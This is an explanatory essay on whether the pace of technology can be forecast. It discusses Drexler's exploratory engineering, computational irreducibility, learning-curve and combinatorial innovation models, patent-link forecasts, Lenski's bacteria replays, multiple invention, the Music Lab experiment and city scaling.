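Physics can rule out some devices without any information about the inventor. One of Nielsen's examples was the no-cloning theorem, which physicists proved in 1982 using facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. The theorem says that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device copies state *a*, producing *aa*, and also copies state *b*, producing *bb*. Quantum mechanics requires that it turn the combined state *a + b* into *aa + bb*. But a true copy of the combined state would be (*a + b*)(*a + b*), which equals *aa + ab + ba + bb*. The results differ, so the device cannot copy the combined state, however intelligent its designer. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict how politics, society and the economy would develop.

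Physics can also show that something is possible. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whom Hanson invited to the debate but who did not comment, made a method out of this in the 1980s and 1990s and called it exploratory engineering. An ordinary engineer needs a design that a factory can build now and that will sell against its rivals. Drexler's method drops both requirements:

1. Choose a device that relies only on well-tested physics.
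2. Make the design simple enough to analyse, even if a more complicated one would work better.
3. Wherever a quantity is uncertain, assume an unfavourable value and leave a wide safety margin.
4. If the device still works on paper, conclude that devices at least this good are possible.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to a mechanical computer made of rods about a nanometre wide, a few times the width of an atom. Each rod has knobs, and it can slide only if no knob on a crossing rod is in its way. The position of one rod therefore controls whether another can move, as one transistor controls another in a chip. Drexler expected electronic computers to be faster, but he chose rods because their motion is easier to calculate.

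Heat threatens such a small machine because it makes every part jitter. A part held in place with stiffness k moves a typical distance of √(k_B·T/k), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this distance is 0.02 nanometres. If a knob has to move 0.2 nanometres to cause an error, the chance of finding it that far out in a given direction is less than 1 in 10²¹. Halving the stiffness raises this bound to about 1 in 30 billion, so a moderate margin of stiffness makes errors much less likely. Drexler estimated that a million of these mechanical switches would fit in a cube 400 nanometres across, which is smaller than most bacteria, and perform about a billion steps a second on less than a tenth of a microwatt.

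The result holds regardless of how intelligent the engineers are. If the analysis is correct, a superintelligence could do at least this well, while results like the no-cloning theorem limit how much better it could do. Forecasters can therefore put bounds on what machines beyond Vinge's horizon could build, though the bounds may be very far apart. They can't use the result to predict who will build the computer or when, or even whether anyone will, since engineers may find something better first.

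Space flight shows the strength and the limits of this kind of reasoning. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid fuel could leave the Earth. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite 54 years later, on a rocket they had developed to carry nuclear warheads. Tsiolkovsky was right about what was possible, but he could not have predicted nuclear weapons or the Cold War from his equations.

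Rockets also had an advantage that Drexler's computer may lack, because engineers could start with small ones and improve them. A design may be possible even though no feasible series of steps leads to it. A stone arch stands once it is complete but falls down if it is half built, so builders with nothing to support it during construction could prove that the finished arch would stand and still be unable to build it. Drexler's rods pose a similar problem, since the obvious tool for placing atoms so precisely is another machine of the same kind. He proposed to start with proteins, which living cells already assemble atom by atom, and use them to make tools for working with stiffer materials.

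A 2006 review by the American National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict which lines of research would lead to such systems. No one has yet built the computer, but this doesn't refute Drexler's claim that it is possible. A superintelligence might find a route that people have missed, but greater intelligence would not help if every route includes an impossible step.

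## Can the pace of technology be derived from its parts?

Neither Drexler's method nor Kurzweil's comparison with a gas shows which curve technological progress will follow. Deriving the curve from how components and inventions affect one another would explain why a trend had held and what might end it. Several researchers have built models to try to do this, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram has given a reason to think that such a derivation is impossible for many complex systems.

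### Systems without shortcuts

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if even someone who knows its rule and starting state exactly can't find its state after a million steps faster than by working through all million. This is a different obstacle from chaos. The rule of doubling a number and dropping the whole-number part is chaotic, but someone who knows the starting number exactly can skip ahead. Starting from 1/7, the rule gives 2/7, 4/7 and then 1/7 again, so the values repeat every three steps and the value after a million steps is 2/7.

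Wolfram studied the problem with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that all change colour together. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns that soon settle down or repeat, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram suggested that most of the complicated ones are irreducible, and that irreducibility in nature is why complex systems are so hard to understand. If technology were irreducible, no calculation could predict the technology of 2045 without working through the inventions in between.

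However, a forecaster rarely needs to know the colour of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules by replacing each block of cells with a single cell and looking for a new rule for these larger cells. The new rule had to be exact, meaning that summarizing the row and then applying the new rule gave the same result as running the original system and then summarizing.

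One of their successes was rule 146, which produces a random-looking pattern. They counted a block of three cells as black only if all three were black. The blocks then follow a very simple rule, in which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A run of nine black blocks loses one at each end every step and disappears after five steps. This can be worked out without running rule 146, although the block pattern doesn't show where the single black cells will be.

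Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They didn't know whether the other 16 were impossible to coarse-grain or only needed more computing power. The result is limited because some of the new rules were as complicated as the old ones, and because Rule 110 was the only rule they knew to be irreducible, since it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. They found a predictable summary of Rule 110, but it was trivial. The rule never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so anyone who records only whether a block of five cells shows that sequence can predict that it will not appear after the first row.

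*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) applies the result to economies and concludes that prediction may simply depend on finding the right level of description. This hasn't been established for technology. Israeli and Goldenfeld could test each summary because they knew the underlying rule, but nobody knows a rule by which technology changes. They showed that irreducible detail doesn't make every total unpredictable, which removes one argument against Kurzweil, but not that the price of a solar panel, or any other total people care about, is predictable.

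### Components that depend on one another

Part of the answer may lie in how engineers design a product. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and a typical figure is 20 per cent. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, derived this pattern from a model of trial and error. A product in their model consists of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component forces changes in those linked to it, as a heavier engine requires stronger brakes. In the simplest case, every component affects d components, including itself. Each attempt at improvement then has three steps:

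1. Pick a component at random.
2. Give it and the components it affects new costs, also at random.
3. Keep the change if the total cost falls, and otherwise go back to the old design.

Suppose first that d = 1, so that no component affects any other, and that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A component that costs 0.1 has a 10 per cent chance of improving when someone tries to change it. Once it costs 0.01, the chance is 1 per cent. Each success halves the cost on average, but the chance of success falls in proportion to the cost, and the expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t).

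A change that affects d components succeeds only if their new costs add up to less than their old ones. The chance of this is proportional to the current cost raised to the power d, because all d new costs must be low at the same time. Halving the cost therefore makes the next success 2ᵈ times as rare. In the long run, cost is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d.

| Components affected by a change (d) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
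|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 32-fold |

The typical 20 per cent is close to the figure for d = 3. The long-run rate doesn't depend on the number of parts, so a product with thousands of parts could improve as quickly as one with ten if each part affects the same number of others in both products.

In real designs, some components are connected to more parts than others, which creates bottlenecks. Engineers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest way is the one that disturbs the fewest parts. The component that is hardest to improve, even in the easiest way, eventually dominates the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. If several components are equally hard to improve, their lucky and unlucky periods partly cancel out and the total cost falls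 steadily, but if one is much harder than the rest, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. Whether a trend is smooth can therefore depend on the product's design as well as on how many people are trying to improve it.

The model relates cost to the number of attempts, whereas Kurzweil's law is about change over time. If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, it falls by about 8 per cent a year when cumulative production grows by 30 per cent a year, but by only 3 per cent a year when production grows by 10 per cent. Cost therefore falls at a steady rate over time only if production, or whatever else represents the number of attempts, keeps growing exponentially. For solar panels, that growth depends on how many panels people buy, which we cannot derive from the panel's design.

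McNerney and colleagues proposed a test of the link between design and learning rate. Engineers already draw up tables showing which components affect which others, such as one for a car's brake system with 13 components. Researchers could calculate d from such tables for many products and see whether products with higher values improved more slowly. But a table of whole systems, such as "fuel system", gives a different d from a table of single parts. Researchers also cannot count attempts directly. The exponent is actually −1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. γ is difficult to measure separately, and a researcher who can choose it freely for each product can make any learning rate fit.

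Comparisons between industries give the model some support. In 2020, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt argued that simple, standardized energy technologies such as solar panels get cheaper faster with experience than complex or customized ones such as nuclear power stations. But nuclear power stations also face stricter safety rules and are far fewer in number, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of linked components. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that models of this type leave out the exchange between science and technology. A discovery about materials, for instance, could make many cheaper designs available at once, whereas in the model every attempt draws from the same distribution. The model explains why costs might follow this kind of curve, but forecasters still have to estimate the exponent from past prices.

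### Circuits made from circuits

In the component model, engineers improve a fixed design. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak instead studied how new technologies arise. Their paper, *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004, published in a journal in 2006), treats invention as the recombination of existing devices. The devices are logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1.

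The simulation began with a single device, a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step, the computer randomly wired together up to 12 existing circuits and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit met a need better or more efficiently than any earlier circuit, the computer kept it and could use it as a component in later ones.

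When the list contained only needs that help with addition, within 64,000 steps the simulation produced a circuit that adds two 8-digit binary numbers. There are more than 10¹⁷⁷˒⁵⁵⁴ possible functions with as many inputs and outputs, so random wiring alone would have had essentially no chance of finding the right one. The simulation succeeded because simple circuits that met simple needs became parts of more complicated ones. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate need for a "full adder," which adds two digits and a carried digit, the simulation failed to find even a 2-digit adder in a million steps.

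This gives a forecaster some information about the order of inventions, since complicated devices need simpler ones first. But the order isn't strict. When the full adder was on the list, the computer occasionally found the 2-digit adder before it, because circuits that partly worked as full adders were also useful for the larger task. In some runs it invented the logical operation "if A then B" before the simpler "not", and for a while used it to build many other circuits. Even a forecaster who knew all the rules of the simulation couldn't have said which of the two operations would come first.

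The timing varied even more. With a broad list of needs, some runs took over 675,000 steps to find a 4-digit adder, while the run with the narrow list found an 8-digit adder in less than a tenth as many steps. The pace therefore depended heavily on which needs the experimenters had listed, and in the real world new technologies create needs of their own. Inventions also came in clusters, since one useful component quickly made others possible. The simulation supports the idea that technology builds on itself, but it doesn't give a general rate.

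### A long quiet period, then an explosion

Other researchers have tried to calculate such a rate by counting combinations. Kauffman, who denies that anyone can list future inventions, helped to write an equation that counts them without naming them. It first appeared in Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version with only two constants:

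M(t+1) = M(t) + P Σ αⁱ C(M(t), i).

Here M(t) is the number of different goods at step t, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The sum runs from i = 1 to M. Each combination of i goods has a probability Pαⁱ of producing a new good in one step. If P = 1 and α = 0.01, the chance is one in a hundred for modifying a single good, one in ten thousand for combining two and one in a million for combining three.

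With 10 goods there are 10 singles, 45 pairs and 120 triples. Modifying single goods produces 0.1 new goods per step on average, and combinations add almost nothing. With 1,000 goods, modification produces 10 new goods per step, pairs produce 50 and triples 166, because the number of possible combinations has grown much faster than the number of goods. The whole sum equals P[(1 + α)ᴹ − 1], so it is easy to calculate the path from 10 goods:

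| Step | Number of goods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 17 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 150 | 54 |
| 200 | 115 |
| 225 | 205 |
| 240 | 542 |
| 241 | 760 |
| 242 | about 2,700 |
| 243 | over 300 billion |

For the first 150 steps, growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth of slightly over 1 per cent per step. A forecaster who extended that trend would expect about 155 goods at step 243.

The date of the explosion depends on both constants. When there are n goods, the average wait for the next one is 1/(P[(1 + α)ⁿ − 1]) steps. These waits shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Steel and colleagues used this sum to calculate the average date in a version of the model where chance decides when each good appears. For a start of 10 goods, it gives:

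| P | α | Average step at which the explosion occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 242 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 269 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 483 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 89 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 280 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 616 |

Lowering P by 10 per cent delays the explosion by 11 per cent, and lowering α by the same proportion delays it by 16 per cent. A chaotic system would be more sensitive than this, but the delays are still long compared with the explosion, which is over in a few steps. Koppl and colleagues think that the same process has operated since people first made tools from several parts, about 300,000 years ago. If we spread the 242 steps over that period, an error of 10 per cent in P moves the Industrial Revolution by about 33,000 years. Even if both constants were known exactly, chance alone would give the date a standard deviation of about 12 steps, or 15,000 years.

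Koppl and colleagues use the equation to argue that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as Protestantism or English political institutions. In their account, people tinkered at a constant rate, and an explosion was bound to follow sooner or later. They chose the constants so that the model roughly matched world output from AD 1 to 2015, limiting combinations to four goods. The match is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the model has nine adjustable values and takes population growth from historical estimates, so part of the sudden rise in output was already in the input data. They described their task as explaining the past, which they considered easier than predicting the future.

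Supporters of the equation have applied it much more widely. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the equation roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules since the Big Bang, of living species and of tools, and takes this as a sign that it captures something fundamental. But almost any process with strong positive feedback starts slowly and then speeds up, so a rough fit to that shape doesn't show that recombination is the cause. A proper test would need counts of distinct goods over a long period and an estimate of how often combinations succeed.

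Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The TAP equation* that the timing of the explosion is essentially impossible to predict until it is under way. In one version of the equation, modifying single goods makes the total grow by 1 per cent a step, while each larger combination has a one in a million chance of success. The explosion comes at around step 210, when there are about 17 goods. Thirty steps earlier there are 12, and combinations have raised the growth rate from 1 per cent to 1.03 per cent. A statistician could not detect that increase in ordinary economic data. A forecaster who knew the equation and its constants could still calculate the date, so the difficulty is learning them in time.

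The explosion may also never come, because goods can disappear, as carriage harnesses did when people bought cars. When Steel and colleagues gave each good a 1 per cent chance of disappearing at every step, seven of ten simulated histories exploded and in the other three every good died out. Cortês and colleagues found that losses have to be close to a critical rate to delay an explosion for long. In one case, losing 0.1 per cent of goods per step delayed the explosion only from step 85 to step 94, while losing 0.49 per cent delayed it to step 327. At 1 per cent, it never happened.

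*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related work in which the ageing of inventions prevents an explosion in some cases. A simpler limit, which Cortês and colleagues left for later study, is that people have to test the combinations, and the number of inventors doesn't grow as fast as the number of possible combinations. With 1,000 goods, there are 166 million triples to test. If inventors can test only a fixed number per year and the success rate stays the same, the number of goods grows linearly. The equation therefore explodes only because it assumes that people always have enough time to test the combinations, which would be less unrealistic if machines could do the testing.

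### Forecasts from links between fields

Forecasters can use patent records to account for recombination without predicting an explosion. Patents cite earlier patents, and these citations show roughly which fields each field draws on. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used nearly 10 million American patents in about 650 fields. In their model, a field's growth depends on the growth of its own research effort and the growth of the fields it cites.

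They illustrate it with two fields whose research efforts grow by 2 and 5 per cent a year. If neither used the other's knowledge, their stocks of knowledge would grow at those same rates. If each draws equally on both fields, the rates become 2.75 and 4.25 per cent. Doubling the growth of research effort in the slower field, from 2 to 4 per cent, then raises its knowledge growth to 4.25 per cent and the other field's to 4.75 per cent. The strength of the feedback depends on a constant β. If β were above 1, growth would keep accelerating, much as in the equation of the adjacent possible. Estimates from the patent data range from 0.85 to 0.94, so the links are strong but not enough to cause this acceleration.

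To test the model, Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data from 1947 to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared the results with standard forecasts that used only a field's own history. Including links between fields reduced the average error by 20 percentage points. For a field that produced 100 patents, an improvement of that size would reduce an error of 50 patents to 30. The forecasts improved in 63 per cent of fields, but were significantly worse in 18 per cent. When the researchers also supplied the actual later growth of neighbouring fields, the average gain rose to 28 points and 86 per cent of fields improved. A real forecaster would not have had that information, but the result shows how strongly growth in one field is related to growth in the fields linked to it.

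The result is useful evidence that interactions between fields contain information that separate trends miss. But it isn't a complete backtest, because the fields come from the patent office's latest classification, which includes categories that a forecaster in 2002 would not have known about. The set of fields was also fixed, so the model could not forecast the appearance of a new one, the kind of event that Kauffman considers unpredictable. Linked growth rates also don't prove that one field's progress causes another's, since a boom in computing could raise patenting in both. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) still treats as an open question how a shock spreads from one sector's innovation to another's.

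More patents don't necessarily mean better products. But also in 2020, Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee examined 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had measured over time, and found that those whose patents were more central in the citation network tended to improve faster. A forecaster could use this to estimate roughly how fast a technology will improve when it has patents but no long record of prices or performance. The estimate would still be based on a correlation among past technologies, rather than derived from the technology's parts.

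## Do the comparisons with living things and societies hold?

When researchers can't derive a technology's rate of progress from its parts, they often compare it to a system that scientists have studied more closely. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and expects it to accelerate, while Modis expects it to level off like a population of rabbits. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues from evolution that most inventions were bound to happen. An experiment with pop songs suggests instead that success is partly luck, and a theory of cities implies that innovations must come faster and faster. These comparisons can fail because the claim isn't true even of animals or cities, or because technology differs from them in a relevant way.

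### Replaying the history of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life started again from some early point, it would produce a very different living world. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, even in a million replays. He attributed this to contingency, meaning the outcome depended on earlier events that did not have to happen.

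The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010) draws the opposite conclusion from convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. He argues in *Evolution* that evolution has surprisingly few options. Flight evolved at least twice, perhaps four times, among the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. The poisonous frogs of Madagascar strikingly resemble the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America, and some bacteria build compartments with protein shells like the coats of viruses.

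These examples show that evolution can repeat itself but not how often it does, because nobody has a full list of the occasions when it could have and didn't. The count also depends on how we describe the outcome. A woodpecker digs grubs out of dead wood with its beak, while a Madagascan lemur called the aye-aye gnaws a hole and hooks them out with a long, thin finger, so evolution repeated the way of life but not the anatomy. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, the biologist Jonathan Losos argues that biologists should find out why convergence occurs in some cases and not others, rather than just adding to the lists of cases for and against it.

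### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could run his replay, but biologists have since done it on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day his team moves 1 per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold over six or seven generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample that it can later revive.

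The populations have improved in much the same way. Over 50,000 generations, the fitness of a typical population, meaning how well it competes against its ancestor, rose by about 70 per cent. Two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. The genetic changes varied more. Mutations often occurred in the same genes but rarely at the same point in the DNA, and half of the populations began to mutate much faster than the rest.

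The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 had evolved this ability after 65,000 generations.

Citrate use could have come from a single very rare mutation that might have occurred in any population at any time, or it could have depended on earlier mutations. To find out, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's past and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change had made it possible, or at least much more likely.

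*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) helped explain the long delay. The ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful to the original bacteria, but rivals that had become much better at using glucose would have outcompeted any bacteria that had it. Some of those glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then competition had eased enough for the citrate users to survive and improve.

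Conway Morris accepts that this was a real accident but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can pick up the genes for it from other bacteria. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that all 12 populations would probably have evolved the ability quickly if Lenski had chosen a different strain. Even if they are right, the result depends on the starting strain, and Gould included small differences at the start in what he meant by contingency.

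Gould and Conway Morris are partly describing different things. It is highly predictable that some bacteria somewhere will use citrate, but not that a given population will do so by a given date. One success in 12 is consistent with any chance from about 0.2 to 38 per cent, so even a dozen histories give little information about how likely a rare event was, and historians of technology have only one history to study.

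*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 replay experiments and found that overall performance tends to repeat more than the genes behind it, and that closely related populations tend to repeat each other more than distant ones. The first finding resembles Kurzweil's claim that total progress is regular although single inventions are not. But Lenski keeps conditions constant, whereas inventions change the conditions for later inventors.

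Dependence on history also doesn't always make an outcome unpredictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports that the same mutations occurred repeatedly in separate populations, although many were useful only after certain others had occurred. If the earlier step is nearly certain, the later one can be too, so the telephone's dependence on the battery doesn't make its invention an accident.

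### Inventions that people made twice

Kelly's argument about technology has the same form as Conway Morris's about life. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) reasons that if separate inventors keep arriving at the same things, a second run of history would produce much the same inventions in a similar order. He draws on *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, in which the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases of several people independently making the same discovery or invention at about the same time. For example, four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and the thermometer had at least six inventors, according to a passage quoted in *Simultaneous Invention*.

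The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. He was describing the conditions for a discovery, not predicting its date. Ogburn and Thomas also thought that nobody could know an invention in advance, even if it was inevitable.

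INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. Like lists of convergent animals, it also includes only duplicates, so it doesn't show how many inventions had only one inventor. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed studies that started from a whole population of discoveries instead. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, went through about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970.

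| Sample | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| American patents, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of scientists | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Major inventions, successes and near-successes only | 38% |
| Major inventions, including failed efforts and workable descriptions | 55% |

The samples differ so much mainly because important problems attract more people. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2 or 3 per cent a year, it will more likely than not still be unmade after 20 years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of that is only 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that central discoveries do not depend much on particular people, but that minor ones do.

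Duplication can be frequent even when luck plays a large part. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, about 368 apples have one hand on them, 264 have two or more, and 368 have none. Duplicates make up 42 per cent of the grasped apples, yet more than a third of all the apples go untouched. With about 890 men, the share of duplicates would be 38 per cent, the same as Potter's figure, and 41 per cent of the apples would go untouched.

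Somebody may still pick the remaining apples later, so the game shows how inventions can be delayed, rather than lost for good. An analysis quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily estimates when each of a set of major inventions first became straightforward to make. Thirty appeared more than a century after that date, all but one before 1900. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward and all within fifty. These estimates rely on hindsight, but they suggest that calling an invention "inevitable" is now a better guide to when it will appear than it used to be.

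Simultaneous inventors also share most of their history. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both worked in the United States in the 1870s, with the same batteries, telegraphs and published science. They resemble two of Lenski's replays from generation 20,000 or later, after the preparatory steps had happened. Their near-tie is good evidence that somebody would have invented the telephone soon after 1876, but weak evidence that a history that diverged from ours in 1600 would have produced it at all.

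Separated communities are a better test. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy describes a study of paper titles that found the two sides' topics grew less similar every year. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague was able to help the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

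The Americas were separated from Europe and Asia for much longer. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly claims that isolated continents developed technologies in a set order. People in the Americas did develop farming, cities and writing independently. But craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, and nobody there seems to have built a cart, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull one. A forecaster who used Europe's history to predict American transport would have correctly expected that people could discover the wheel, but would have wrongly expected them to build carts with it.

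### Where technology departs from evolution

The Spanish complexity scientist Ricard Solé and five co-authors, including Kauffman, make a more careful comparison in their review *The Evolutionary Ecology of Technological Innovations* (2013). They accept that new designs, like new species, descend from old ones with changes, that some survive and others don't, and that both histories contain convergence and contingency. But they stress that people plan technologies, which has no equivalent in nature.

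Planning matters because natural selection can't preserve a change for its future usefulness. In Lenski's experiment, bacteria that could use citrate had to compete from the moment they appeared. Investors, however, can keep a poor technology alive because they expect it to improve. In the 1950s solar cells were far too expensive for ordinary electricity, but the American government bought them for satellites. Foresight can therefore keep a design in use at a stage when natural selection would have eliminated it. It can also make technology less predictable, because a forecast then depends on what investors believe.

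Inventors also borrow from distant lineages. A solar firm can adopt a saw that another industry developed, whereas a bird can't acquire a bat's genes for echolocation. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, one of Solé's co-authors, studied the history of the cornet, a small relative of the trumpet. Cornet makers copied parts of one another's designs, so the branches of the instrument's family tree keep rejoining, and a tree describes cornets less well than it describes most animals. The difference is one of degree, because bacteria also exchange genes. But borrowing weakens any argument from independent invention, because two similar designs may have a common source.

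An abandoned technology can return, whereas an extinct species normally cannot. In 1900 American manufacturers built more electric cars than petrol ones. Electric cars had almost disappeared by the 1930s but came back in the twenty-first century with much better batteries. A forecaster who treated their decline as an extinction would have been badly wrong, but the error would not have shown for about seventy years.

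It is also unclear what the environment selects in technology. Biologists may disagree about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, but they can count offspring. If a bankrupt firm's phone disappears from the shops while its camera design survives in a rival's phone, whether the technology has died depends on whether we follow the firm, the phone or the camera. Unless we choose the unit in advance, we can make "the fittest technology survives" fit any outcome, so we can't use it to make predictions.

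### Hosts, parasites and plain trends

Mario Coccia, an Italian economist, makes a much bolder comparison and attaches a formula to it. Coccia (2019), in *Technological Parasitism*, treats a component such as a phone's camera as a parasite and the phone as its host, because the component is of no use alone. He assumes that both improve along S-curves. While both are far below their ceilings, each grows almost exponentially, at rates b₁ for the host and b₂ for the parasite. Their levels of performance, H and P, then obey

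P = A·Hᴮ, with B = b₂/b₁,

where A is a constant. If B is above 1, the component improves faster than its host. Coccia calls this symbiosis and predicts that the whole technology is likely to develop rapidly. For American farm tractors between 1920 and 1968, he took the engine's fuel efficiency as P. For H he used the share of the engine's power that the tractor could apply to pulling. He found B = 1.74, and the formula accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of fuel efficiency.

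A close fit is weak evidence that the two technologies affect each other, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates fit such a formula perfectly, even if they are unrelated. If one country's rice harvest grows by 2 per cent a year and another country's phone calls grow by 3.5 per cent, B is about 1.7. The assumption that the host is far below its ceiling is also doubtful in the tractor example, because a tractor that can use half of its engine's power for pulling can at most double that share.

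The formula also adds very little to a plain trend. To forecast the engine, a forecaster must first forecast the tractor. Extending the tractor's trend gives growth of b₁ a year, and multiplying that by B gives b₂, the engine's own past growth rate. The model could do better only if the host were easier to forecast than the parasite, or if news about one arrived before news about the other. Pichler and colleagues found some early information of this sort in patents, but they did so by measuring links between fields rather than by assuming that technologies behave like parasites.

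Solé and his co-authors describe patterns and don't offer a rival forecast, so we can't score their comparison against a trend. But it does suggest things to look for, such as convergence on similar functions or bursts of new designs after a major invention.

### One song in eight worlds

Nobody can replay the market for a technology, but three researchers managed it for music. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment called Music Lab, in which 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, visited a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to songs, rate them and download any they liked. The software assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups:

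- In one group, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, so they chose independently.
- In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, visitors also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song.

Every world began with no downloads, and nobody could see the counts in another world. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, which made popularity harder to ignore.

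When visitors could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Which songs succeeded also varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second version. Quality was measured by downloads in the independent group. The best songs by that measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

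A simple game with an urn shows how such differences can last. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue one. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After a thousand draws the share of red balls barely changes. If the player starts again, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, though an observer who saw only one game might think that some law had fixed it. The total number of balls rises by exactly one at every draw, so a forecaster could predict the total perfectly and still have no idea which colour would end up in the majority.

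Technologies have a feedback of this kind. A popular design attracts suppliers and repair shops, and it often gets cheaper as firms make more of it, whereas a song doesn't change as more people download it. Early luck could therefore matter more for a technology than for a song. But buyers can measure a chip's speed more easily than a song's quality, and a bad enough design will fail however many people chose it at first. Music Lab is good evidence that success can be unpredictable even when quality matters, but it can't show how unpredictable success is for batteries. The experiment also used a fixed list of 48 songs, so it provides no evidence about whether new ones would appear.

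### Cities and the need for faster innovation

In 2007 Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and three co-authors compared cities with living things by measuring what happens as each gets bigger. A mammal's energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4, so each gram of an elephant needs less energy than a gram of a mouse. For cities they fitted

Y = Y₀·Nᵝ,

where N is the population, Y is a total such as wages or patents, and Y₀ and β are constants. When β is above 1, people in larger cities produce more each.

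| American cities | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | −15% |
| Total wages | 1.12 | +9% |
| New patents | 1.27 | +21% |

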